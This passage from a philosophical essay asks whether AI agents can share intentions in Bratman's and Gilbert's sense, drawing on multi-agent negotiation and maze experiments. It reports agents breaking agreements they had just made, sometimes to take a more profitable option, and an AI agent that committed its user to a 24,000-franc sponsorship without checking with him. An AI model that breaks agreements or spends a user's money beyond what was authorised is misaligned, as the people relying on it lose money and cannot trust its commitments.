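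Finally, Sue and Jake might settle every detail on Friday and then paint on Saturday without paying any attention to each other. Asarnow calls such cases "prepackaged" in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*. The responsiveness condition excludes them, and it also requires that people respond to each other in order to achieve something together. Bratman points out that two soldiers fighting to the death respond to each other closely, but not for that purpose.

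### How private consistency becomes cooperation

Bratman claims that the norms of individual planning, applied to intentions with these contents, produce cooperation, so the conditions do more than describe cooperative people. Suppose Jake can't reach the gutters and Sue can. She intends that they paint the house through his intention and plans as well as her own, so helping him is a means to her end. If she promised her only free Saturday to someone else, her intentions would be inconsistent. She is under pressure to be a good partner for the same reason that the traveller is under pressure to buy a ticket.

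In *Review of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Agency*, Szigeti doubts that individual rationality leads so directly to social rationality. He appeals to game theory and to Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. Suppose a committee combines three rankings of suppliers X, Y and Z: Ana's is X, Y, Z; Ben's is Y, Z, X; and the third is Z, X, Y. Each ranking is consistent, but majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the committee has no consistent ranking.

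Bratman could partly answer this. His norms apply to intentions, and rankings are only preferences. If Ana and Ben each intend that the committee choose one supplier, they would fail to settle on means if they left the cycle unresolved, so each has a reason to accept some way out, perhaps drawing lots. This explains why they would look for a solution, but they might not find one. Szigeti concludes that shared agency is possible but can be quite difficult to achieve.

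### Enough, but not required

Bratman offers the conditions as jointly sufficient for shared intention, but doesn't claim that they are necessary. According to Butterfill's lecture notes, *Joint Action Lecture 03*, he used to claim that they were necessary too. The notes discuss a 1993 version of the account and point out that nothing in it excludes other ways of serving the same function. Bratman now calls his approach a "strategy of sufficiency". To show that sharing an intention requires nothing fundamentally new, he needs only one set of ordinary conditions that are together sufficient for it.

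Bratman's conditions are meant to be sufficient for shared intention, not necessary, so failing one doesn't show that a child, an animal or a machine can't share an intention. Similarly, being born in Paris is sufficient for being born in France, but people born elsewhere can be French-born too. Anyone who wants to exclude a candidate that fails a condition needs a further premise, either that the condition is necessary or that the candidate has nothing else that serves the same function.

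The list still helps with that second kind of argument. Bratman allows that different psychological mechanisms could do what his building blocks do, and says that in describing the blocks he is describing their function. A coin that casts the committee's third vote has no intentions, but a much better reason to exclude it is that it also has nothing else that could adjust to Ana's plans or bargain with Ben.

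Ludwig goes further and argues that several of the conditions aren't needed even as parts of a sufficient set. Suppose Sue and Jake try to paint the whole house before a storm arrives. Each has the interlocking intentions, but both doubt that they will finish, and neither is confident that the other will keep going. If they do finish, surely they painted the house together intentionally. So Ludwig thinks the interlocking intentions may be enough, without the beliefs, the interdependence or the common knowledge. Adding these conditions keeps the set sufficient, but so would adding irrelevant ones.

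Ludwig's comparison is deliberately unfair to conditions that, he acknowledges, make the structure of intentions more stable. A defender of Bratman could reply that these conditions belong in the account because it aims to describe something that guides a group as robustly as an intention guides one person. But people also act on individual intentions when they aren't confident of success, so Ludwig's argument is persuasive at least about the belief condition. A candidate's failure to meet that condition is therefore particularly weak evidence that it doesn't share an intention.

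### Can Sue intend what Jake does?

Sue's intention covers Jake's painting as well as her own, but whether Jake paints is up to him. Sellars noticed this difficulty, and David Velleman stated it more sharply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his version, to intend something is to settle a question. If I settle whether we have dinner together, you seem to have no say, so it is hard to see how the dinner is a shared activity.

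Bratman distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. People can intend to perform only their own actions, but Sue can intend that she and Jake paint. In 1997 he argued that such an intention is reasonable if she can predict what Jake will do. Similarly, someone can intend to work on his tan at the beach this afternoon if he can reasonably predict sunshine, though he doesn't control the weather. Critics have wondered whether people can act together while treating each other's actions as something to predict, like the weather.

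Bratman's later answer depends on the interdependence of the intentions. Suppose Sue and Jake both know three things: each intends that they paint the house, each will keep this intention only while knowing that the other has it too, and if both keep it they will paint the house as a result. Then Sue's intention helps to sustain Jake's, and through it brings about their painting. He argues that she can therefore regard the matter as settled by her intention, while recognizing that Jake's intention settles it in the same way. This makes Jake much less like the weather, which doesn't depend on what Sue intends.

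If Sue will intend to paint only if Jake does, and Jake only if Sue does, they could wait for each other and never paint. This is a serious problem for Velleman's own solution, which makes each person's intention conditional on the other's. It is less serious for Bratman because he requires only that the intentions depend on each other to *persist*, so Jake can decide first and tell Sue. Bratman's account does imply that Sue can't yet intend that they paint if she has no idea how Jake will respond to the suggestion. That seems right, since at that stage she is only proposing it.

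### Does "we paint" already mean "we paint together"?

Bratman's account would be circular if Sue had to intend that she and Jake *share the activity* of painting, because it would use sharing to explain sharing. He avoids this by giving "we paint the house" a weak sense, in which it is true of any two people whose painting gets the house painted, even if they ignore each other. In the same weak sense, two strangers on the same plane travel to Boston together. His other conditions therefore have to account for all the differences between partners and strangers.

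The word "we" need not bring sharing back in either, because it can simply refer to Sue and Jake as two individuals, or pick people out by description. Bratman gives the example of intending that those of us in this part of the park run towards a crashed plane. A person can intend this without thinking of the others as already a team.

The reply works well for painting and walking. It is harder to apply to conversation, because two people who merely talk at the same time aren't conversing even in a weak sense. For such cases, Bratman adopts Christopher Kutz's suggestion that people could acquire the idea of a shared activity from simple cases and then use it in more complex intentions. This removes the logical circle, as long as the simple cases come first.

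Hans Bernhard Schmid argues that if we have agreed to meet for lunch, I don't normally need a separate intention that we meet. I might form an intention that we eat at the Japanese restaurant, but only because we *already* intend to have lunch. *Joint Action Lecture 03* quotes the passage and takes the opposite view, that Bratman's account contains too little collectiveness rather than too much. Schmid's description of the lunch is plausible, but it shows at most that some intentions of the form "that we J" arise from shared ones, and Bratman needs only some that don't.

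### Children, cats and other creatures that don't plan

Hardly anyone painting a house with someone else thinks about the other person's intention that they paint it by way of both their intentions. Small children surely don't think this way, yet they play together. Bratman replies that the complicated contents can be implicit. Sue may consciously intend only that they do this together, while her dispositions show the rest. She adjusts when Jake changes walls, and if she gets in his way she reacts with something like "oh darn it". Bratman also reminds critics that he isn't stating necessary conditions for shared intention.

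The first reply appeals to what is implicit in an agent's plans, so it covers unreflective adults but not creatures that have no plans. Bratman counts dogs, cats and squirrels among agents that pursue goals without planning. Asarnow argues that such agents can still act together. He describes a series of imaginary creatures that have beliefs and desires but no intentions of Bratman's kind, and adds one capacity at a time to see what sort of social life becomes possible.

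The simplest creature has beliefs about what others do but no desires about it, and two such creatures can do little more than adjust to each other. The next creature also wants the other to take part, which can lead it to help. The most important creature can have both beliefs and desires about other minds. Asarnow imagines two of these walking down Fifth Avenue. More than anything else, each wants both of them to walk, wants this to happen through both their desires, and wants each to continue only if the other does. Each also wants them to respond to each other's behaviour, and wants neither to do anything that conflicts with what the other most desires. Both have true beliefs about all of this and about each other's beliefs.

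Almost all of Bratman's conditions have a counterpart here, but these creatures can't plan ahead together, so they could never organize a party or run a company. Asarnow replies that some human cases don't involve planning ahead either. In an example he takes from Bratman, two people happen to meet on Fifth Avenue at 65th Street, walk along chatting, and part at 59th. If these two walked together intentionally, then so did the creatures, at least when the creatures' desires stayed steady and they acted on them.

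Asarnow himself raises an objection based on that last qualification. A desire can fade or lose out to a stronger one without any irrationality, so cooperation between these creatures is precarious. A planner who loses interest halfway down the street is still under some rational pressure to carry on. This difference affects how reliable the sharing is rather than whether it happens, and many human partnerships are unreliable too.

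If Asarnow is right, planning isn't necessary for acting together. Bratman adds that it may not be sufficient. He mentions Michael Tomasello's view that great apes may be able to plan as individuals but unable to share an intention. So knowing whether a creature can plan is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the creature can participate.

### Meeting the conditions without sharing

Ludwig questions how completely the participants' subplans have to mesh. In his example, Sue and Jake agree to paint a house by starting on opposite sides and working clockwise, but they misunderstand each other, and Jake starts further round than Sue expects. Each paints until reaching the place where the other began. It seems clear that they painted the house together intentionally, although their plans didn't mesh completely. Ludwig doesn't describe people who meet all of Bratman's conditions and still don't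 share an intention, which would be the most direct way to refute Bratman's claim that the conditions are sufficient.

Bratman requires each participant to intend that their subplans mesh at every level of detail. If a slip keeps Sue's and Jake's subplans from meshing, they have failed to carry out part of their intention. Bratman can again reply that his conditions are only sufficient, but such slips are so common that Ludwig wonders how many ordinary activities the account would still cover.

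Relaxing the requirement creates a different problem. In one example, two gangsters in Miami belong to rival families, and each has orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each plans to lure the other to a deserted lot and put him in the trunk of a car, and all this is common knowledge between them. Their plans mesh perfectly until they reach the lot. If partial mesh were enough, the gangsters would share an intention to go to New York together, which they obviously don't. Ludwig suggests that participants must intend to have the same understanding of their roles, within a margin of error, but he admits he doesn't know exactly where to draw the line. He thinks this requires adjusting the account rather than abandoning it.

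*Joint Action Lecture 03* describes a case that would be a stronger objection to Bratman's account. Two people each control one axis of a tilting table with a ball on it. One intends that they make the ball hit a red square, and the other intends that they make it hit a blue cross. Each knows the other's aim and takes advantage of it, and their plans mesh because the ball can hit both. They meet Bratman's conditions except that their goals differ. They don't seem to be acting together, since each treats the other's intentions *merely* as opportunities to exploit or constraints to work around. Suppose another pair, Beatrice and Baldric, behave in the same way but happen to have the same goal, and neither makes any use of this. They meet Bratman's conditions, but it is hard to believe that the coincidence is enough to give them a shared intention.

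The example targets the 1993 version of Bratman's account, which had no separate requirement that the intentions depend on each other. Adding that requirement may not help much. Neither player can move the ball to the square alone, so each has a reason to keep the intention only while the other does. Bratman allows intentions to depend on each other because of feasibility in this way. His best reply is probably that Beatrice and Baldric don't intend to respond to each other in support of a joint activity, and wouldn't help each other if one got into difficulty. But if Beatrice can't succeed without Baldric, she has a selfish reason to help him. Bratman could then accept that they share an intention, because he lets people take part for different reasons, including selfish ones.

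The lecture notes support the table example only provisionally, and a related one less confidently. In the related example, two enemies are handcuffed to the steering wheel of the same car, and each wants them both to go over a cliff. One intends to force the other to cooperate at gunpoint. Then she loses her gun and realizes she doesn't need it, because her enemy already intends the same thing. Only her means have changed, not her goal, and it is unclear whether they now drive off the cliff together or merely at the same time.

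## Do AI systems meet Bratman's conditions?

Of the three accounts, Bratman's is the most open to machines, because it defines an intention by its role in planning. A computer could in principle have a state that plays the same role as the traveller's intention to visit Boston. A follower of Searle can reply that no such state is an intention unless it also has original intentionality, but that requirement comes from Searle's theory of mind, not from Bratman's conditions.

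*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in 1990 as choice with commitment. Their analysis follows Bratman's in holding that an agent with an intention keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, and needn't intend every side effect it expects. For example, someone who orders from a distant supplier may foresee the delivery lorry's exhaust fumes without intending them.

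Evidence that an AI system has such states can come from its behaviour or from inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine a model's internal representations separately from its dispositions to act. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone. An agent's message that it "plans" to contact three suppliers may only imitate the messages people write, and an internal state that resembles a plan may have little effect on what the system does in ordinary use. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises the second problem, criticizing researchers who conclude that a model has an intention just because one of its internal states fits a list of what intentions typically do.

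### Planning a rhyme

The philosopher Iwan Williams looks for such states in his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", which he explains in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* He uses five features of human intentions, several from Bratman: they direct behaviour rather than describe the world, can concern the distant future, can leave details open (as an intention to find a well-paid job does), commit the person to one option, and shape later planning. He doesn't offer these as a definition, and he thinks a state could have some of them to a greater or lesser degree.

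One of his two candidates comes from work by Eric Todd and colleagues. They gave language models pairs of opposites, such as "rich" and "poor", and then a single word whose opposite the models had to supply. They found an internal pattern, which they call a function vector, that helps the model produce the opposite. When they inserted this pattern into a model that was given only the word "common", the model produced "rare". The pattern seems to stand for a task, and it makes the model carry out that task.

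His other candidate comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active inside Claude before it began the second line, and influenced the words in the middle of the line as well as the last one. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report similar planning in much smaller models, with as few as a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They could change the rhyme at the end of a line, and the words leading up to it, by altering a model's internal state at the end of the previous line.

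This is good evidence of planning over a short distance. Williams finds much less evidence of commitment. "Grab it" and "habit" are active in Claude at the same time as "rabbit", and all of them affect what Claude writes. The model assigns a probability to each possible last word, and a further step picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a second run may end the poem differently. An intention, unlike a desire, would have settled which word to use. Williams allows that researchers may yet find another state that settles such choices, but he suspects that these networks mostly just bias the outcome, because that is good enough for their tasks.

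Williams also questions whether these states *direct* anything. According to some philosophers, a state has a function only if it exists because of its effects, as hearts exist because they pump blood. In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next word of texts that people wrote, and writes nothing itself. A state that later steers its writing could be a by-product of learning to predict. This objection is weaker for models that were also trained on text they generated themselves. It also matters less to Bratman, who describes what intentions do and doesn't require them to have any particular history.

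A more serious limitation is that the rhyme concerns only what Claude itself will write, whereas Sue has to intend that *she and Jake* paint the house. Neither of Williams's candidates is about a joint activity. Behaviour can be some evidence of such an intention, as when Sue lends Jake her ladder. But an AI assistant helps almost anyone with almost anything, so the purchasing agent helping Ben find a missing price list is poor evidence that it intends that the committee choose a supplier. Help that Ben hadn't asked for, and that made sense only as a means to the committee's choice, would be better evidence.

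### Does the agent stick to a plan?

Over longer periods, the behaviour of AI agents looks more like commitment. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it cautioned that its tasks could no longer give reliable estimates above 16 hours. A model that completes a task of that length has directed many steps at one result, though it may take far less time than the person would. Its success also doesn't show what kept it on course. If it rereads its instructions before each step, perhaps nothing persists between steps except that text.

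Bratman's defenders could accept an AI agent's saved plan as a form of persistence. Ana may forget about a meeting until her diary reminds her, but it would be odd to say she had stopped intending to go. If the saved plan does for the agent what the diary does for Ana, the model and the file together might play the role of an intention. But the agent would have to treat the plan as settling what to do, not read the file and then ignore it.

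*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that chatbots settle anything in this way. People can't consider every option, so they commit to one and then deliberate only about options compatible with it, even if this means missing the best course of action. According to the paper, chatbots instead choose approximately the best output by a measure of reward. If so, they have objectives but not intentions in Bratman's sense. However, the inference from how engineers train a model to how the trained model works is rather quick. A model could learn from reward to stick to its plans, just as a person can learn from experience to keep to a timetable. Experiments can test whether models do stick to their plans.

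Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, object more generally that a language model isn't an autonomous agent at all. Drawing on embodied theories of mind, which tie the mind to a body and its interaction with its surroundings, they set three conditions for agency. First, an agent must be the product of its own activity, as a living body is, whereas a language model's activity neither produces the model nor even directly affects it. Second, an agent must generate its own norms or goals. Third, it must be the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the environment. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third.

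Machines can now come closer to meeting the third condition. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes personal agents that start up on a schedule, keep a memory between sessions and send messages on their users' behalf. Such an agent doesn't wait for a prompt, although somebody had to set the schedule. The other two conditions are harder to meet, but Bratman's theory doesn't require them. Ana didn't set the committee's goal either, since the company gave it to her, but she can still intend to pursue it. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that Ana took the job for her own reasons and that the agent has none. That is a real difference, but it would exclude the agent from Bratman's kind of sharing only if intentions had to rest on goals the agent had set for itself, and Bratman lets people share an intention even when one coerced the other into it.

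Barandiaran and Almendros think language models are more than tools. They call ChatGPT "a library-that-talks" and argue that people who work with such systems can acquire a new, "midtended" form of agency, which is closer to producing an intention than to using an instrument. On this view, the agent may change how Ana forms her own intentions without having intentions itself.

### Wood, stone and broken agreements

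Bratman also requires participants to intend that their subplans mesh, and to respond to each other as they carry them out. *When Plans Collide*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses his theory to divide joint planning by AI agents into three stages. The agents must learn what they need to know about each other, commit to one shared plan rather than two parallel ones, and then act on it. Pairs of agents in the paper's negotiation game went wrong at every stage. They disclosed too little, settled on early proposals made without enough information, and dropped plans they had agreed to.

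*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) gives detailed figures for a game of the same kind. Two agents buy from one limited stock of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each has private projects, for example one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. They send up to five messages each and then place their orders simultaneously. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any resource, neither scores that round. Each game lasts four rounds. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played in every pairing, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds. The researchers used only problems that each model could solve alone when it had all the information, so a pair's failure wasn't due to the puzzle being too hard.

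Pairs of agents scored much higher when they could talk. When their projects conflicted most, pairs that couldn't talk reached 18.0% of the best possible joint score, and pairs that could talk reached 63.2%. When the projects were fully compatible, talking raised the score from 56.8% to 87.2%. The agents also showed a kind of responsiveness to obvious failure, at least in their behaviour. After ordering too much, they almost never placed the same orders again, and 83.3% of the rounds that followed such a failure produced points.

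But agents often didn't do what they had agreed to. A language model used as a judge found a broken agreement in 17.1% of all rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds where the pair ordered too much. Sometimes an agent proposed a division, its partner accepted, and the agent then worked out an allocation from scratch in its private notes, without mentioning the proposal. In other cases the proposer noticed a more profitable option and took it. The judge agreed only moderately with human annotators, so these percentages are approximate.

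Yao and colleagues also tested whether a lack of information caused the trouble. In one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini, they showed each agent all of the other's projects before the two started talking.

| | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best possible joint score | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds in which the pair ordered too much | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
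| Poor allocations that the pair repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with a broken agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

The agents avoided more collisions, but they broke agreements about as often as before and became more likely to repeat a poor plan. They often stuck to an early plan when better ones were in plain view, which counts against the claim that chatbots always choose the best available option. Their behavior also doesn't quite fit Bratman's account of planning agents, who don't reconsider their plans without a reason. These agents kept plans they had reason to reconsider and broke agreements, often without good reason.

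The results in *When Plans Collide* are less bleak than its statement that pairs "consistently fail". Of the games that Yao and colleagues ran, 81.7% included at least one round with the best joint result, and two copies of GPT-5 mini reached it in 86.9% of rounds when their projects were compatible. The researchers did not compare these results with those of human pairs, and people also accept first offers too readily and sometimes break their word. The agents' private projects also make some failures hard to interpret. An agent that breaks an agreement to score more points may have lost track of the plan or may be pursuing its own score, and the researchers say they can't yet separate the two.

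*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) removes that complication by giving both agents the same goal. It tested 32 models on small mazes. Each agent saw a map with about half the squares hidden, the two maps together showed the whole maze, and the agents had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps. In one exchange between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and then column, and the other read them as column and then row. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same either way, so neither noticed at first. Ludwig's two painters similarly misunderstood where each would start, and he thought they still painted the house together. So the agents may still have been sharing a plan, though the mistake shows how easily they can fail to carry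 one out. Much of the gap disappeared when a stronger model began the conversation and then handed over to a weaker one, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in how the agents set up the task.

An AI agent can also understand its partner without cooperating well with it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language models negotiate the sale of a car. Agents given information about the other side formed fairly accurate beliefs about what their partner wanted, but the pairs didn't clearly reach better deals, even when the agents drew up a plan for each trade. In one exchange, each agent's plan made sense by itself, but the two plans worked against each other. The buyer offered a larger down payment to get a higher trade-in price for the old car, and on the next turn the seller offered accessories to bring the trade-in price back down.

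METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined a common effort, so large numbers of agents can sometimes combine their work. But that number doesn't show whether each agent intended the effort to succeed by way of the others' intentions, which is one of Bratman's conditions.

These experiments leave out Bratman's condition that the intentions depend on each other. If Ana and Ben tell the agent that they no longer need a supplier and it stops work, its goal depended on theirs. But if the agent breaks down, Ana and Ben will still intend that the committee choose a supplier and will finish the shortlist by hand, so the dependence runs in only one direction. It could become mutual if the company's rules required the agent's vote for any decision. However, a rule requiring a coin toss would make Ana just as dependent on the coin, which intends nothing. To meet Bratman's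 condition, she would have to keep her intention because the agent *intends* the choice, and not merely because the rules require its vote.

### Common knowledge with a model

Nobody works through all the levels of common knowledge, and Bratman accepts that much of it can be implicit, so a simpler condition might be enough. Ana and the agent would each need to have good reason to rely on the other's intention, and to act in a way that makes sense only if the other is relying on theirs.

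It isn't enough for both sides to have access to the same documents. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a goal or plan can stay in a shared file while its significance changes. Suppose the committee's file says to find the cheapest supplier. At lunch, Ana and Ben hear that the warehouse is running out of stock, so they now care most about fast delivery. They both know what the file says and that the agent has read it. But they would now interpret it differently than before, while the agent still ranks suppliers by price.

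People usually repair such gaps by asking, acknowledging and correcting. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, which found that language models do this less than people and seem to respond as if understanding were already shared. A fluent answer can therefore make Ana think that she and the agent understand each other when neither has checked. The knowledge can also be one-sided, because Ana may learn a good deal about how the agent behaves while the agent keeps no record of what she expects.

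Memory loss can also make coordination harder. In some of the wood-and-stone games, one agent lost its record of the earlier rounds. Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini reached the best joint result less often in those games, by 7.7 and 6.3 percentage points, though Claude 4.5 Sonnet did slightly better. If the purchasing agent starts each day with an empty memory, it and Ana have to establish again on Tuesday whatever they both knew on Monday.

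Ana also needs to know what the agent intends, if it intends anything, and its reports are an uncertain guide. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal state and then asked the model about that state. In some circumstances the models detected the insertion and named the concept correctly, and they had some ability to recall their earlier internal states. So a model's report about its internal state can sometimes depend on that state. But this isn't enough for Ana to treat the sentence "I'm going to check the delivery times" as the agent's knowledge of its own intention, and whether it then checks them is better evidence.

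### When programmers wrote the commitment in

AI researchers once built joint intention into software directly. Cohen and Levesque extended their theory from one agent to a team with the idea of a joint persistent goal. In simplified form, a team has a joint persistent goal of achieving something, for a given reason, when three things hold:

1. The members mutually believe that they haven't achieved it yet.
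2. They mutually know that they all want to achieve it.
3. They will go on mutually believing that each of them has it as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that they have achieved it, that they can't, or that the reason no longer applies.

Under this definition, a member has a weak goal if she is still trying to bring the result about, or if she has privately discovered that it is achieved, impossible or no longer needed and is now trying to make this mutually believed. Members therefore may not stop without trying to let the others know. If the purchasing agent found out that the committee's favourite supplier had gone bankrupt, it would have to tell Ana and Ben as well as drop that supplier from its own plans.

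In 1997 Milind Tambe used joint persistent goals in STEAM, software for teams of artificial agents. In an earlier simulation of military helicopters without such goals, he had seen a scout fly ahead of its company and crash into a hillside, while the rest waited indefinitely for its report. STEAM gave the agents explicit team goals and general rules for teamwork, including a rule to tell the others when a goal had been achieved or had become impossible. The agents also weighed the drawbacks of sending a message against the risk of staying silent.

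Tambe's simulated pilots did some of what Bratman says a shared intention does, though hardly anyone would say they had minds. They coordinated their actions in pursuit of a joint activity, and a member couldn't drop the commitment without telling the team. But they couldn't bargain in ordinary language about whether to fly the mission. Today's language models can discuss almost any plan fluently, but they often fail to keep their agreements, as the wood-and-stone game showed. Yao and colleagues recommend adding "commitment scaffolds", software that holds an agent to its agreements when it acts, and Tambe's program was largely a scaffold of this sort.

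*PieArena* (2026), which tests language models on business-school negotiations, gives its agents a "shared-intentionality" module that infers the other side's perspective and preferences, and a planning module that sets goals for each round. These abilities are useful in a partner, but they don't meet Bratman's conditions by themselves, because they would be equally useful to the Mafia man who forces his victim into the trunk of a car.

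### Illusion, minimal action or missing partner

*Acting with AI*, by Yao, is the firmest in denying that AI systems really share activities with people. Yao, who also worked on the wood-and-stone game, argues that current systems don't form the required intentions, have no normative commitments and can't take part in genuine common knowledge. In Yao's view, they produce a "functional illusion" of shared activity by adjusting to feedback, breaking goals into steps and keeping track of a long conversation, so users trust them as they would a competent colleague. Yao therefore uses Bratman's conditions to work out where an interaction went wrong and who should be legally responsible for the harm.

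He distinguishes three types of interaction:

- **Pure tool use.** The person controls each step, as with a calculator. The ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings applies.
- **Collaborative planning.** Either the person sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it, or the system gives recommendations that the person carries out. Yao compares these cases with the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation.
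- **Autonomous drift.** The agent changes its own intermediate goals or takes new steps without checking with the user. Yao compares this with an employee who leaves the job to go off on a "frolic" of his own, and also with strict liability for products.

One of Yao's cases comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao classes this as collaborative planning in which the person set the goal and the agent chose the means. He considers it crucial whether the sponsorship was part of a plan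 they shared or only a means that the agent chose and never proposed to Heyneman.

In Bratman's terms, the agent's subplan didn't mesh with Heyneman's, because he couldn't have carried out his part of it. That alone doesn't rule out a shared intention, since Sue and Jake can share one before they agree on a colour. The agent's failure to check does count against it, because someone who intends the plans to mesh has a reason to ask before spending a partner's money. But an overconfident human assistant might have made the same mistake, and nobody would infer that the assistant had no intentions.

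Yao's legal framework doesn't depend on his claim that the sharing is an illusion. It relies on logs of what the person and the agent did, and he says that looking inside the network can't yet give courts the evidence they need. He supports the illusion claim by citing a 2004 paper, which is thin support for a claim about current systems. The claim is also harder to defend on Bratman's account than on Searle's. On Bratman's account, a shared intention is whatever plays a certain role, so a system that played that role would have a real shared intention, and the sharing could be an illusion only if some part of the role were missing. Yao's best candidate for the missing part is normative commitment. The broken agreements in the wood-and-stone game support him to some extent, but they show only how often certain models failed, not that a model couldn't be built to do better.

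Anna Strasser takes the opposite approach and weakens the conditions. Philosophers have mostly modelled joint action on competent adults, she argues, yet adults also do things together with small children, who couldn't meet Bratman's demands. In such cases the adult can do more to keep the activity joint. Strasser proposes minimal conditions on which an artificial system might likewise take part in a joint action without having everything an adult human has. This is compatible with Bratman's account, which gives sufficient conditions for joint action, not necessary ones. But minimal conditions may count too many interactions as joint actions. A satnav updates its route when the driver misses a turn, but few people would say that she and the satnav intend to reach Leeds together. A child also wants things, and can object to the plan or wander off. If that is why the child counts as a partner,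 showing that a machine coordinates as well as a child won't be enough to make it one.

This leads to the view that an AI system lacks the standing of an other, someone with a point of view whose say Ana has to take into account. Bratman's account has a similar requirement, that each participant rely on the other's intention rather than bypass it. Suppose the agent proposes a supplier that Ana dislikes. If she gives it her reasons and it changes the shortlist, she has worked through whatever plans it may have. If she alters its internal state, as Maar and colleagues did with the rhymes, she has bypassed them, much as Jake would if he dragged Sue's arm along the wall. Ana would rarely need to do that, because she can usually edit the agent's instructions instead. It is hard to say whether editing them is more like persuading a colleague, giving him orders or taking control of him.

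If Ana is ready to overwrite the agent's plan whenever it becomes inconvenient, she isn't relying on its intention in the way Bratman requires. That would be a fact about how she treats the agent, and she could treat Ben almost as badly, so it doesn't show that the agent has no intentions for her to rely on. Bratman doesn't make obligation essential, so whether she would also owe the agent anything is a question for Gilbert's account.

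### Is the agent a participant on the committee?

Ana and Ben can meet Bratman's conditions between themselves, so they can share an intention to choose a supplier whether or not the agent shares it.

On the evidence from 2025 and 2026, a language model with ordinary tools and a set of instructions most probably doesn't share the intention. Models plan ahead and respond to partners, but nobody has found an internal state that commits them to one option as an intention does, let alone such a state about what a group will do. In experiments, they often fail to act on agreements they have just made, and they tend to assume a common understanding without checking it. A stronger model might do better on the behavioural tests, since most of the models in the wood-and-stone game and the mazes were not the strongest available by autumn 2026.

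Failing Bratman's conditions wouldn't exclude the agent if something else served the same function. The company could give it a lasting record of what the committee has agreed, and software like Tambe's that stops it from placing orders that break an agreement or silently abandoning a task. Suppose Ben then asks for delivery within ten days. The agent removes the slow suppliers, notices that the remaining ones exceed Ana's price limit, and asks Ana and Ben how to resolve the conflict. A day later, a cheaper supplier makes a late offer. The agent keeps the agreed supplier and asks whether Ana and Ben want to reopen the decision. When they cancel the purchase, it stops and tells the suppliers.

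An agent that reliably behaved like this, in situations its designers hadn't anticipated, would do most of what Bratman says a shared intention does. Bratman would have little reason of his own to exclude it, though Searle still would. An agent that writes "agreed" and then orders from someone else might leave the same meeting minutes, so to tell the two apart, Ana and Ben would have to look at what the agent does between the vote and the delivery.

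## What is Gilbert's joint commitment, and could an AI system be party to one?

Gilbert holds that people who intend something together have bound themselves to it, and that none of them can end that commitment alone. She thinks Bratman's account misdescribes shared intention, because it lets either of two house painters end theirs by giving up his or her own part. On Gilbert's view, an AI agent would therefore need more than plans to take part. It would have to be able to bind itself to other people and bind them to itself.

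### Two people out for a walk

Gilbert's best-known example is two people walking together. Suppose Tom asks Jane whether she'd like to walk to the river, and she says, "Yes, let's." According to *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Michael and Salice, 2016), each will then usually feel obliged to keep to a pace the other can manage, to wait while the other ties a shoelace, and not to veer off into the woods without explanation. If Tom does veer off, Jane will think she is entitled to reprimand him. A stranger who happened to be walking at the same speed would have no grounds to complain.

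To explain where Jane's entitlement comes from, Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment: What It Is and Why It Matters*, starts with one person's decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. When she notices, she rightly criticizes herself. Even if she chose the café on a whim, her decision gave her sufficient reason to go there, other things being equal. Gilbert calls this a commitment of the will, because Sophia's will alone produced it. She can therefore cancel it on her own by changing her mind.

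A joint commitment is a commitment of the will too, but two or more people impose it on themselves as one. In the basic case it arises like this:

1. Each person openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others in a particular way, for example to intend as a body to walk to the river.
2. Each understands that the commitment will exist only if the others express the same readiness.
3. It becomes common knowledge among them that they have all done so.

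Tom's question and Jane's answer are enough to create a joint commitment, and less can also be enough. In an example from Gilbert's 2009 paper, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. The two exchange pleased glances and start working out the details, and so they share an intention without making an agreement.

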